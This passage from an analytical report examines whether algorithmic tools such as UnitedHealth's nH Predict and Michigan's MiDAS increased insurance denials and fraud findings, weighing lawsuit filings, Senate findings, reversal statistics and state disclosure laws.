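The plaintiffs describe the same job differently. In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), their lawyers, Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, argue that the tool's "recommendations" dictate coverage in practice. They allege that the company evaluates coordinators on how closely they follow the tool and disciplines or dismisses those who deviate.

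The news site STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had set a target for that year of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the prediction. For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, that is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for clinical judgment. If it applied to the average across a coordinator's patients, the coordinator could approve one long stay but would need shorter stays for other patients. Either way, coordinators had a reason to refer patients to a medical director as the predicted discharge date approached.

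UnitedHealth says physicians make every denial by applying Medicare's criteria to the individual patient. It has also offered documents to show that medical directors' pay doesn't depend on how many requests they approve or deny. But those documents don't address the allegation about coordinators, because coordinators choose which cases the directors see.

UnitedHealth's lawyers also claim more than their witness, Druga, swore to. They cite Druga's statement to support their claim that medical directors have "never relied on" nH Predict to refuse an admission. Druga swore, in the present tense, that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care and does not "currently" use it in prior authorization. Druga also said that from 2019 until May 2023, reviewers ran an nH Predict report when they referred a request for nursing facility care to a medical director. Medical directors were the only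 people who could refuse an admission, and they may have had the prediction when they made those decisions.

Even if UnitedHealth's account is entirely true, the tool could still increase denials by changing when reviews take place. Suppose 100 patients each need 24 days of care, and a medical director ends coverage after one review in ten. With a single review on day 20, 10 patients lose coverage early. If a prediction of 16 days prompts the coordinator to add a review on day 15, 10 patients lose coverage then and 9 of the remaining 90 lose it on day 20, 19 in total. In both cases, physicians make every decision and apply the same criteria. A long prediction could reduce denials by postponing the first review.

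Settling who makes the denials wouldn't show whether the tool increases them. None of these denials is automated under the earlier no-human definition, but some could be under the changed-outcome definition.

### What the Senate investigators found

In October 2024, the Senate subcommittee's Democratic majority staff published their review of more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together covered nearly 60 percent of Medicare Advantage members. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS denied requests for admission to post-acute facilities at about three times their overall denial rates, and Humana did so at more than 16 times its overall rate.

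UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for all requests barely changed, at 7.3 percent in 2019 and 7.6 percent in 2022, so the rise was not visible in the figures that insurers report to Medicare. The largest relative increase was for nursing facilities, from 1.4 percent in 2019 to 12.6 percent in 2022.

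Notes in a January 2022 presentation describe a coordinator who "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the notes are mistaken if they suggest that the tool decided admissions. Nobody has established who wrote them. Even if the tool didn't decide admissions, it could still have influenced them, and Druga has since confirmed that reviewers were running nH Predict reports for some admission requests at the time.

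The other is a March 2021 agenda announcing that UnitedHealthcare was moving post-acute care to naviHealth. The staff rely on it for their view that denials accelerated once naviHealth took over.

The report's best evidence that software increased denials is about a different product, UnitedHealthcare's "HCE Auto Authorization Model". It sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that staff had to review. According to the minutes of an April 2021 meeting, early testing had produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials, because of evidence against approval that the original reviewer had missed. A committee tentatively approved the model the next month.

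The reference to an original reviewer suggests that the testers compared decisions on the same cases with and without the model. If so, the test is stronger evidence that the model caused additional denials than a comparison between years would be. UnitedHealthcare read the result as evidence that those denials were correct. The subcommittee's staff noted that clinicians still made the denials. The staff gave no figure for the size of the increase and did not establish how much of the later rise in post-acute denials came from this model.

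In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees met to discuss using machine learning to identify post-acute cases likely to lead to an appeal. An email described the goal as "making the correct decision early in the process". The Senate staff suspected the company might correct only the denials that patients were likely to contest. If it did, its overturn rate would fall, but people who never appeal would be no better off.

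### CVS and Humana

CVS's denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable from 2019 to 2022, but the number of requests it reviewed rose by 57.5 percent while its membership grew by about 40 percent. At a constant denial rate, that would mean about 12 percent more denials per member.

CVS's documents also show how an insurer can choose settings for approve-only software by their effect on spending. In 2019 the company tested a model for approving hospital and post-acute admissions automatically. It counted an approval as a "mistake" if its own staff had judged that the request should be denied. The company compared two settings on nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests:

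| Setting | "Mistake" rate | Estimated net effect for CVS |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize savings | 1.5% | Saves about $3.6 million |
| Maximize automatic approvals | 2.1% | Loses more than $400,000 |

Under the savings setting, the mistake rate was 5.2 percent for post-acute admissions and 0.5 percent for ordinary hospital admissions. In this test, an approval by the model counted as a mistake if staff had denied the request, even if the staff were wrong. A later presentation suggested automatic approval for only 2 percent of Medicare Advantage post-acute admissions. CVS told the subcommittee that it didn't use the model for real decisions until May 2023, and then only for nursing facilities.

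In April 2021, under pressure to find savings in Medicare Advantage, CVS also introduced Post-Acute Analytics, a vendor's system that used AI to track patients and reduce spending on nursing facilities. By November, CVS expected the system to save $77.3 million over three years. It stopped using the system in 2023. The forecast doesn't show whether the system raised denials, because the savings could also have come from better discharge planning.

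Humana's denial rate for long-term care hospitals grew by 54 percent between 2020 and 2022, an increase the staff traced to people. In late 2021, more than 100 Humana reviewers attended each of two training sessions on these hospitals. One presentation stressed that they were a "high cost intervention", and in both sessions the correct answer to the sample case was to refuse admission. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, but the staff found no documents showing that predictive software caused the increase.

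Humana had suspended some reviews in 2020 to free up hospital beds during the pandemic, which makes the 54 percent increase less striking. Its 2022 denial rate was only 7 percent above the 2019 rate, so most of the increase could have been a return to normal that would have happened even without the training.

### Did nH Predict cause the rise?

The argument against nH Predict relies heavily on timing: UnitedHealthcare brought in naviHealth and its algorithm, and denials more than doubled. Riebel and colleagues make this argument, and a federal magistrate judge repeated it when deciding which documents UnitedHealth had to hand over. But a lot changed in those years besides the tool:

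| Year | Post-acute requests denied | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.7% | naviHealth started some work for UnitedHealthcare in July, according to Druga |
| 2020 | 10.9% | The pandemic began and Medicare relaxed some admission rules; a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought naviHealth |
| 2021 | 16.3% | UnitedHealthcare moved post-acute care to naviHealth, according to the Senate staff, and approved two other automation tools |
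| 2022 | 22.7% | naviHealth's first full year in charge, according to the Senate staff |

The two sources disagree about when the "before" period ended. If naviHealth started in July 2019, the rate rose by only 2.2 percentage points in the tool's first full year and faster in the next two. If it took over in 2021, the timing fits better, but the increase from 2019 to 2020 came too early for naviHealth to have caused it. Both dates could be right if naviHealth took on the work in stages, and Druga said that it began with "certain" services in 2019.

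Even with a clear starting date, the comparison would measure the effect of the whole contractor, not just its software. NaviHealth brought its own reviewers, training and instructions. Doctors also had to complete a checklist in its online portal before submitting a request. Any of these could have changed the denial rate, and strict instructions alone might have produced the same increase without an algorithm.

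The Senate's figures also suggest that nH Predict doesn't explain the whole rise in denials. Between 2019 and 2022, the denial rate rose by 11.2 percentage points for nursing facilities but by 14 points for post-acute care as a whole. Either the rates for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals rose by more, or those hospitals made up a larger share of requests by 2022. The subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate increased for every type of post-acute facility, but UnitedHealth says under oath that naviHealth doesn't use the tool for either kind of hospital. If so, at least some of the rise had another cause.

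Nationally, too, denial rates are highest where UnitedHealth says the tool plays no part. In the federal figures for June 2024, insurers refused more than half of the requests for each kind of hospital, but only 12 percent of those for nursing facilities. So insurers can refuse a lot of care without nH Predict. This comparison doesn't rule out that the tool raised denials for nursing facilities, because these hospitals cost more and apply different criteria.

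If, as UnitedHealth says, naviHealth stopped running the reports for admission requests in May 2023, the June 2024 figures describe a process without the tool. In that case, they aren't evidence that nH Predict was causing denials of admission that year.

In June 2024, after reviewers had stopped running the tool's reports, naviHealth refused 14 percent of nursing facility requests, slightly more than UnitedHealthcare's 12.6 percent in 2022. If the reports had been the main reason for the increase, the rate would probably have fallen once reviewers stopped using them. The comparison is loose, because naviHealth's figure covers several insurers and a single month, and reviewers might have kept habits they formed while using the tool. It is still some evidence that the tool was not the main cause of refusals of admission.

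### Decisions to end a stay

The evidence so far concerns admission to nursing facilities, but the strongest suspicion about nH Predict is that it makes patients leave too soon. The plaintiffs' lawyers blur this distinction by describing the 22.7 percent as denials in cases where a patient's doctors had found "continued" care necessary, when the subcommittee counted requests for admission.

Most of the plaintiffs' complaints do concern continued care. Riebel and colleagues list ten occasions on which UnitedHealth allegedly ended coverage for seven patients, after roughly 8 to 19 days. Gene Lokken, whose estate gives the case its name, lost coverage after about 19 days. Frank Perry lost it four times, after about 19, 10, 12 and 14 days. An eighth patient, William Hull, allegedly got no post-acute coverage at all, although UnitedHealth Group points out that his complaint describes three weeks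 of inpatient rehabilitation.

A short stay isn't evidence of a wrong decision unless we know how ill the patient was. A simple first test would be to compare each date with the tool's prediction for that patient, though ten decisions chosen for a lawsuit couldn't represent all the others.

Nursing homes were complaining about early cutoffs before the lawsuit. Rajeev Kumar, vice president of a society for long-term care doctors, told Fortune (2022) that the problem involved "pretty much all" plans. Several insurers had hired naviHealth, so a fault in a shared tool could explain this, but so could the financial incentive insurers share to shorten stays.

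A count of terminated stays would be harder to interpret than a count of refused admissions. Before Medicare coverage of a nursing stay ends, the facility must give the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, even if everyone agrees that the patient is ready to go home. The number of notices therefore overstates the number of disputed decisions. Patients get a more detailed explanation only if they appeal, so counting those explanations would leave out patients who disagreed with the decision but didn't appeal.

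No insurer has published figures that would solve this problem. In the lawsuit, UnitedHealth Group has agreed to give the plaintiffs data on how many notices it issued. It also offered the records of a random sample of the people they want to represent, and said in February 2026 that the plaintiffs had not responded. If those records include the predictions, they would be much more useful than more denial rates, because an expert could check whether coverage ended unusually often on or just before the predicted day, and whether that happened even when the facility's notes described a patient who still needed daily skilled care.

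A cluster of denials at the predicted day would be good evidence that the prediction influenced them, but not proof that they were wrong. Without a scheduled review, some patients might have stayed longer than they needed to. To find out how many patients lost care they needed, independent clinicians would have to read the records without seeing the prediction.

### The Lokken case

The families of Lokken and another patient sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. A court can't use state law to decide whether these patients were entitled to more days in a nursing facility or whether a doctor's judgment was reasonable.

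The claims for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into a contract survived. Both depend on UnitedHealth's plan documents, in which the company promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs say that nH Predict made those decisions instead. In June 2025 the judge confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the plan documents.

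The two sides then fought over evidence. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on March 9, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave the plaintiffs much of what they had asked for:

| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth can withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions | The tool's source code, data and rules, and the medical guidelines behind it |
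| Policies and training for nursing facility reviews since 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals |
| Evaluation, pay and discipline records for coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | Disciplinary records for all other naviHealth employees |
| Savings it expected on post-acute care from buying naviHealth | General figures on its revenue and profits |
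| Reviews of nH Predict by its internal AI board, and government investigations of AI in post-acute care | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

The records on coordinators could settle whether the 1 percent target existed and what happened to staff who missed it. Documents on expected savings could show whether UnitedHealth bought naviHealth to shorten stays, which is a question of deliberate policy more than of software.

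Without the code and data, the plaintiffs' experts can't run the tool to see, for instance, how the predicted stay changes if a patient lives alone. They also can't check whether its training data included stays that insurers had cut short. They may still be able to judge its accuracy from old predictions and any internal studies, because the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce all documents that analyze or discuss the tool.

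Elkins excluded the two kinds of hospital because UnitedHealth had sworn that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict there and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. That is reasonable for a contract case but unhelpful for finding out what caused the denials, because hospitals where the tool apparently isn't used are the natural comparison group. If UnitedHealth's policies became stricter in all three settings at once, something other than nH Predict was probably responsible.

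The court hasn't yet decided whether the plaintiffs can represent other patients. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives them until December 31, 2026, to ask for class certification and gives UnitedHealth until March 4, 2027, to respond. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Several of the original patients have died. The caption of UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, lists representatives of their estates in place of two more plaintiffs, Carol Clemens and William Hull.

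### What a verdict would establish

As in the PxDx lawsuit, a verdict for the plaintiffs would mean only that UnitedHealth broke a promise about who makes coverage decisions. The company could lose even if every patient was ready to go home when coverage ended.

UnitedHealth could also win even if the tool increased denials. If jurors believed that physicians really made each decision, they could find that the company kept its promise. The tool might still have increased denials by prompting earlier reviews, as in the example of the 100 patients.

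The way the plaintiffs calculate damages makes a verdict even less informative about denials. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), one measure is the amount that members overpaid in premiums for a review process they didn't get. An award on that basis wouldn't require anyone to count the extra denials or the lost days of care. UnitedHealth wants to add the defense that courts can't second-guess prices filed with a regulator, but the plaintiffs say it raised this too late. A settlement like the one in the UMR case would establish even less about denials than a verdict.

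The evidence disclosed during the case could therefore matter more than the result, especially predictions matched to the dates when coverage ended. Much of it may stay confidential because it contains medical records.

Humana members filed a similar lawsuit over nH Predict in federal court in Kentucky in December 2023. Humana doesn't own naviHealth, so the case could help separate the effects of the tool from those of UnitedHealth's management. If stays ended on the predicted day at both insurers, a shared cause such as the tool or naviHealth's instructions would be more likely. A simple before-and-after comparison at Humana would be difficult because its contract with naviHealth dates from August 2017 and the subcommittee's data begin in 2019.

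## Evidence from unemployment, car, home and other insurance

Nobody has published a comparison of nH Predict's decisions with decisions that reviewers made without it. The closest comparison comes from unemployment insurance. Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed tens of thousands of its own fraud findings and counted reversals separately for findings that software made alone and findings that also went to an investigator.

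### How MiDAS found fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went live on October 1, 2013. In August 2015, the state's unemployment agency stopped letting it decide fraud cases on its own. Its fraud findings differed from ordinary denials because the agency had often already paid the benefits, and it then demanded the money back with a penalty.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how MiDAS compared each person's benefits with the wages that employers reported for each quarter. The agency asked employers to break those wages down by week. If an employer didn't, the software divided each quarter's total equally over the 13 weeks.

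If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and collected benefits for the other eight, MiDAS would record wages of $500 for each of the 13 weeks, so the person would appear to have worked while claiming to be unemployed. One plaintiff, Khadija Cole, supposedly earned exactly $733.45 every week for three months.

MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire, which asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they thought they were entitled to benefits. People who had chosen paperless contact got a generic email that told them to check their online account but didn't mention fraud. They had 10 days to answer, and people who used the post had 14. The software treated it as intentional fraud if someone didn't answer in time, or if they chose "I needed the money" as the reason, even if they had just said in the previous answer that they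 hadn't lied.

Because MiDAS could search back six years, many questionnaires went to people who had stopped collecting benefits and no longer checked their accounts. When letters came back undeliverable, the software kept sending mail to the same address. Unless the person appealed within 30 days, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages. Another plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits plus a $28,380 penalty.

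A finding like this could involve software, paperwork and policy. The employer had left out the weekly wages, the software used an average instead, and the agency had decided to treat a failure to reply as fraud. There is also some evidence of the motive for automation. A contractor, CSG Government Solutions, recommended it partly because "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud".

### Reversals with and without an investigator

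The results of the full review are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It covers findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

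Comparisons like this are rare because they require a record of who took each step, many decisions of both kinds, and a review that doesn't depend on appeals. The federal audit of Medicare Advantage denials didn't depend on appeals, but it had only 430 eligible files.

If the software's findings had been reversed at the investigators' rate, there would have been about 16,500 fewer reversals. That difference may partly reflect the kinds of cases each handled, and not just the harm done by removing people from the process, because the agency didn't choose at random which cases went to an investigator. Cases in which the person never replied were easy for software to close, while an employer's written objection might have prompted a closer look.

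The standard of review also affected the reversal rates. According to the court, the reviewers overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to respond. A federal monitoring report had found that most of the intentional fraud cases it examined were automated decisions of this kind. The software's reversal rate was therefore bound to be high, whether or not the claimants had committed fraud.

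The agency wrote that in most reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The 85 percent is best read as the share of fraud accusations that the agency could not support, not as the share of people who were entitled to the benefits.

The better-known reversal rate of 93 percent comes from an earlier stage of the review. The Associated Press (2017) reported it for 22,427 findings that the software had made alone. If those cases are among the 40,195, about 75 percent of the remaining ones must have been reversed for the overall rate to be 85 percent.

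### What the investigators missed

A reversal rate of 44 percent is still very high for decisions that involved a trained person. The reasons appear in an interim count, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872:

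| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged quarterly wages | 72% |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| A hearing office sent the case back | 0.5% |

Wage averaging accounts for reversals in about 34 percent of all the cases reviewed, and everything else for about 13 percent. The largest problem in the human group was therefore the wage-averaging rule. Staff could make the same findings as the software using the same decision trees, and they would get the same wrong result by correctly applying a bad formula.

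The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. The agency then reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers often didn't, so missing paperwork now helped claimants instead of counting against them. Some of the people cleared this way may have worked while collecting benefits, but the agency couldn't prove it.

MiDAS also had an ordinary software fault. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a major problem with importing data. MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed. The published reversal counts have no separate category for this fault.

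### How many findings were automated

The shares in the review imply that software alone made 64 percent of the unappealed findings. But the agency had estimated that only about 14.8 percent of its fraud findings potentially resulted from "auto-adjudication", as an earlier group of plaintiffs used the term. The plaintiffs in the 2020 case counted everyone whose case had passed through the software's decision trees, whether or not staff were also involved. That was all 67,740 people on the state's list.

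MiDAS kept unusually good records, but people still disagreed about what they meant. For each stage of a case, its log listed the employee who had moved the case forward, or "batch" if the software had done so. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee entered some old questionnaire answers and opened the file. About four hours later, the case went from awaiting a decision to closed, and the log listed that step as "batch". One agency employee testified that she saw no evidence of an automated decision, and another swore that she had decided the case herself.

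Even so, Michigan's records come closer than any insurer's published data to separating the three explanations. The log records which steps the software took, the reversal reasons identify some of the missing information, and the decision trees and contractor documents show the policy. But the reversal reasons are available for only some of the findings that involved staff, so nobody can use them to divide all 62,784 findings by cause.

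### Settlements and a new system

In a February 2017 federal settlement, the agency committed to the changes it had made after turning off automated fraud decisions. By that August, it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

A separate class action, *Bauserman*, ended in a $20 million settlement. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) reports that a judge gave final approval on January 29, 2024. According to an explainer by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), about 3,000 people share the money, while roughly 40,000 were wrongly accused.

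Cahoo and her fellow plaintiffs did less well. The judge saw strong evidence that MiDAS had violated basic due process, but refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone else because the system had harmed people in such different ways. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that two agency supervisors were immune from the suit, partly because these plaintiffs had lost no ongoing benefits and could have appealed before the state collected anything (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). Four plaintiffs later settled with the contractors for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. The contractors' lawyers said their clients would have won at trial.

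The agency kept using MiDAS for other work for another 11 years. Its replacement, MiUI, launched on November 9, 2026. Officials want MiUI to automate standard procedures so that staff can spend more time on complex claims (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*). Health insurers describe a similar division of labor. How well it works in Michigan will depend on which claims the system treats as standard.

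### Software in car and home claims

After a crash or a storm, an insurer must decide whether the policy covers the damage and how much to pay. Software can estimate repair costs from photographs and give the claim a fraud score, which may send it to an investigator. If a car would cost too much to repair, software estimates its value before the damage from the prices of similar cars.

The association of state regulators that surveyed health insurers has also asked car and home insurers similar questions. In its 2022 survey of 193 car insurers, 88 percent said they used AI, planned to use it or were exploring it, and 70 percent said so for claims. Among 194 home insurers in 2023, the figures were 70 percent overall and 54 percent for claims. As in the health survey, these are percentages of companies, not claims, and they include companies that were only considering AI.

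The regulators also collect yearly counts of claims that insurers closed without payment, a category much wider than denials. It includes claims for less than the deductible, such as $1,500 of damage to a home insured with a $2,000 deductible, and claims that drivers withdraw because the other driver's insurer has paid. The count can also rise because an insurer raised its deductibles. The count alone therefore can't show how many claims an insurer denied, or how many of those denials came from software, paperwork errors or insurer policy.

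### Paying too little

Denial rates also exclude underpayment, which may be the bigger problem in car and home insurance. If an insurer pays $9,000 for a car worth $10,000, it records the claim as paid.

Many policies promise the "actual cash value" of the property, which is roughly what it was worth just before the loss. Valuation software can apply the same deduction to every car. For example, some owners have challenged a deduction made on the assumption that buyers bargain the advertised price down. If the deduction is $500 too large and an insurer applies it to 90,000 cars, the owners lose $45 million even though the insurer denied none of their claims.

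Courts have disagreed about whether owners can challenge such calculations together. In April 2026 a federal appeals court voted 10 to 7 to undo a class action by the owners of 90,000 vehicles that State Farm had declared total losses. The majority thought State Farm had a right to show that it had paid individual owners a fair price, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action* (2026). A flawed formula could still produce a fair price, because an error in one part of a valuation can cancel out an error in another. But Law360's *State Farm Says Insureds' $7M Fee Bid Ignores Case Losses* reports that State Farm was found liable in two Seattle class actions for underpaying owners of totaled vehicles.

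*Calif. Homeowners Win Cert. In State Farm Underpayment Suit* (Patti, 2025) reports that a judge let nearly 200,000 California homeowners sue State Farm together over home insurance payments. The plaintiffs object that when State Farm reduces its payment for replacement materials to allow for wear, it also reduces its payment for the sales tax on them (Top Class Actions, 2025). If a roof was half worn out and new materials cost $10,000 plus $800 in tax, State Farm would pay $5,000 for the materials and $400 for the tax. The plaintiffs think it owes the full $800 in tax.

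In disputes like these, the records can show fairly well whether a deduction came from insurer policy rather than software or a paperwork error. The valuation or payment statement can show the deduction, the insurer treats everyone in the same position the same way, and the customer's paperwork doesn't affect the result. Software may do the arithmetic, but a clerk with the same instructions would get the same answer. The remaining question is whether the customer's insurance contract allows the deduction.

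The causes are harder to separate when adjusters judge the damage case by case. In December 2026 State Farm settled more than 900 lawsuits by Oklahoma customers who said it hadn't adequately repaired or replaced their storm-damaged roofs. Hand (2026), in *State Farm settles more than 900 lawsuits in Oklahoma*, reports that the company's chief executive was about to be compelled to testify and that the state attorney general's suit continues. Los Angeles County also sued the company in August 2026, seeking at least $160 million in restitution and alleging that it failed to pay benefits due after the 2025 fires (Legum and Crosby, 2026, *LA County sues State Farm for false advertising, stiffing wildfire victims*).

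A large number of complaints doesn't show whether adjusters made separate mistakes or followed an instruction. The insurer's internal procedures would be much better evidence. Alabama's supreme court ordered State Farm to disclose claims-handling procedures that the company considers trade secrets, subject to court review (Rabb, 2026, *State Farm Must Give Up Trade Secrets in Claims Lawsuits*). Plaintiffs in the state may now find such procedures easier to get.

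### Did State Farm's screening delay Black homeowners' claims?

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Matteson, Illinois, sued State Farm in December 2022. She alleges that the company's algorithms disproportionately delay claims from Black customers (WGLT, *State Farm accused of covert racial discrimination in claims processing*, 2022). On her theory, software marks some claims as possible fraud, and the customers who filed them then face more questions and longer waits.

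Huskey reported damage to her roof. According to the complaint in *Huskey v. State Farm Fire and Casualty Company*, State Farm took nearly four months to grant the claim, and then covered only repairs inside the house. She estimated that she spoke with the company about it 20 to 30 times. Meanwhile, the roof leaked into her kitchen and two bathrooms.

Her case alone can't show discrimination, so the plaintiffs also rely on a survey of about 800 homeowners in the Midwest. Black customers of State Farm were 39 percent more likely than white customers to report having to submit extra paperwork. The survey depends on people's memories, and only about 150 of the respondents were Black. It also can't show whether a fraud score, an adjuster or the type of damage led to the requests for extra paperwork.

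If the allegation is right, it shows another way software can create what looks like a paperwork problem. An algorithm flags a claim, an adjuster asks for more receipts, and the file attributes the delay to missing documents. The file wouldn't show that a customer with a lower score hadn't needed the receipts.

State Farm said that the suit didn't reflect its values and that it is committed to treating all customers fairly. In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed some of the plaintiffs' claims under the Fair Housing Act but let part of the case go ahead. She found that they had "plausibly" connected State Farm's policy to the racial disparities, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023). No court has decided whether the allegations are true. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty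 Company* lists the case as ongoing.

The plaintiffs could probably answer the question using State Farm's internal records if those records include each claim's fraud score, the documents the adjuster requested and the date of payment. They would also need each customer's race and a way to compare claims for similar damage.

### South Africa's inquiry into medical schemes

An inquiry in South Africa had the kind of outcome data that the Illinois plaintiffs lack. Medical schemes, the country's nonprofit health insurers, can recover money from doctors and other providers they suspect of fraud, waste or abuse. In 2019 some Black providers alleged that the schemes were targeting them because of their race. The Council for Medical Schemes, which regulates the schemes, appointed a panel of three lawyers, chaired by Tembeka Ngcukaitobi, to investigate.

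The panel held hearings and asked a statistician, Zaid Kimmie, to analyze cases from 2012 to mid-2019. He compared how often Black providers and other providers were found to have committed fraud, waste or abuse. The data didn't include race, so he inferred it from surnames. Overall, Black providers were about 1.4 times as likely as others to get such a finding. The ratio was about 1.35 at Discovery, the largest administrator, 1.8 at the scheme for government employees, and more than 3 at Medscheme, another administrator.

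In its interim report in January 2021, the panel found no explicit racial bias in the schemes' algorithms, but it considered the unequal results unfair discrimination. In its final report in July 2025, the panel upheld the finding of racial discrimination and also criticized the schemes' procedures as unfair to providers.

The schemes and their administrators objected that surnames are an unreliable guide to race and that their systems don't use racial data. But random mistakes in the surname method would mix the two groups together and make the gap look smaller than it was. Mistakes could exaggerate the gap only if they were related to the fraud findings. Software can also treat groups differently without racial data, for example by relying on where a practice is or how its billing compares with other practices'.

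A stronger objection is that unequal rates don't show how many findings were wrong. A fair system could also produce a gap if the two groups billed differently, for instance because they worked in different specialties or served different patients. To rule that out, independent reviewers would have to re-examine a sample of findings from each group.

The South African figures also combine the work of software and people. An algorithm or a tip-off could start a case, and investigators then asked for records and negotiated repayment. They might find against a provider who couldn't produce old patient notes, for lack of documents. Kimmie's comparison measures the result of the whole process, so it can't show whether the gap arose when software selected providers, when investigators judged their records, or from the rules that both applied.

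## Records and studies that could measure the mix

Separating the effects of software, investigators and rules in the South African cases would have required a record of each step in each case. US health insurers must now disclose more about their denials than they did a few years ago, but they mostly disclose totals.

### Federal disclosure rules

A 2024 CMS regulation requires insurers in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid managed care and the HealthCare.gov marketplace to give a specific reason when they deny a prior authorization request. It also required them to post prior authorization figures on their websites by March 31, 2026. According to KFF, CMS offers templates for these figures but doesn't require a particular format, so anyone comparing insurers may have to collect the numbers from each website.

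A specific reason for a denial helps a doctor correct or contest it, but doesn't show whether software was involved or whether the reason was right. The public figures combine all services, so they can hide a sharp rise in denials for one service, as UnitedHealthcare's overall rate did with post-acute care.

For the 2027 plan year, marketplace insurers must also report data to CMS on requests made before treatment, the reasons for out-of-network denials, and whether a claim was for behavioral health. None of the additions KFF lists would show whether a person or a program made the decision. KFF suggests that CMS count the claims ever denied for a given reason, instead of adding up all the reasons. Researchers could then calculate what share of claims were denied at some stage because of a paperwork problem.

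The national association of state insurance regulators collects yearly data on denials, prior authorization and appeals from many insurers in nearly every state, but only regulators see the full data. A short public summary reports an average denial rate of 16 percent for 2024, excluding pharmacy claims.

Medicare Advantage has the most specific federal rules on algorithms. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that an insurer can't decide medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and that a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. Mello and colleagues point out that insurers don't need a process for making sure they meet these standards. The rules don't by themselves produce figures on denials. Ziegler, in *AI-Generated Denials*, argues that the government should also make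 Medicare Advantage insurers share more information about denials.

Other federal rules are vaguer. In Medicaid managed care, "an individual" with appropriate expertise must make any decision to deny services, but the regulations don't mention AI. Employer plans must give every claim a "full and fair" review, and the Department of Labor hasn't yet explained what that means when an insurer uses AI.

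### State laws on human review and disclosure

California's law, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to decide medical necessity. It also requires insurers to assess their AI tools periodically for accuracy. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that four states passed bills against AI denials in 2025. By April 2026, nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights.

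The laws differ a good deal. The examples below come from KFF, a presentation by Carroll (2025) and a law firm's review, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026).

| State | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Illinois | Only a clinical peer can deny care as medically unnecessary |
| Arizona | A medical director must review each such denial individually, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation |
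| Texas | The regulator can inspect an automated system used for these reviews at any time |
| Indiana | An insurer can't downcode a claim on the word of AI alone, unless a health professional reviews the patient's record |
| Utah (from January 2027) | Insurers must tell the regulator, providers and members whether they use AI to review prior authorization requests |
| Washington | Insurers must report how many prior authorization requests they denied with the aid of AI |
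| Maryland | Insurers must report whether they used AI, an algorithm or other software in an adverse decision |

Of these, only the Washington and Maryland laws require insurers to count denials that involved AI. The human-review laws may change how insurers decide, but an outsider can't use them to find out how many denials began with software.

Most of the laws may also leave out the most common denials. KFF notes that almost all of them deal with utilization review, often defined as decisions on whether a patient needed the service, and don't necessarily cover administrative denials. In Massachusetts, medical necessity and experimental treatment together accounted for about 2 percent of denied claim lines. A law limited to those denials would still allow nearly all the denials that claim edits now produce.

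State laws generally don't apply to self-funded employer plans either, because ERISA exempts these plans from most state insurance regulation. Most workers with employer coverage are in such plans, as were the patients in the UMR case, one of the best-documented examples of bulk denial. The human-review laws in the table probably wouldn't cover those denials if they happened today.

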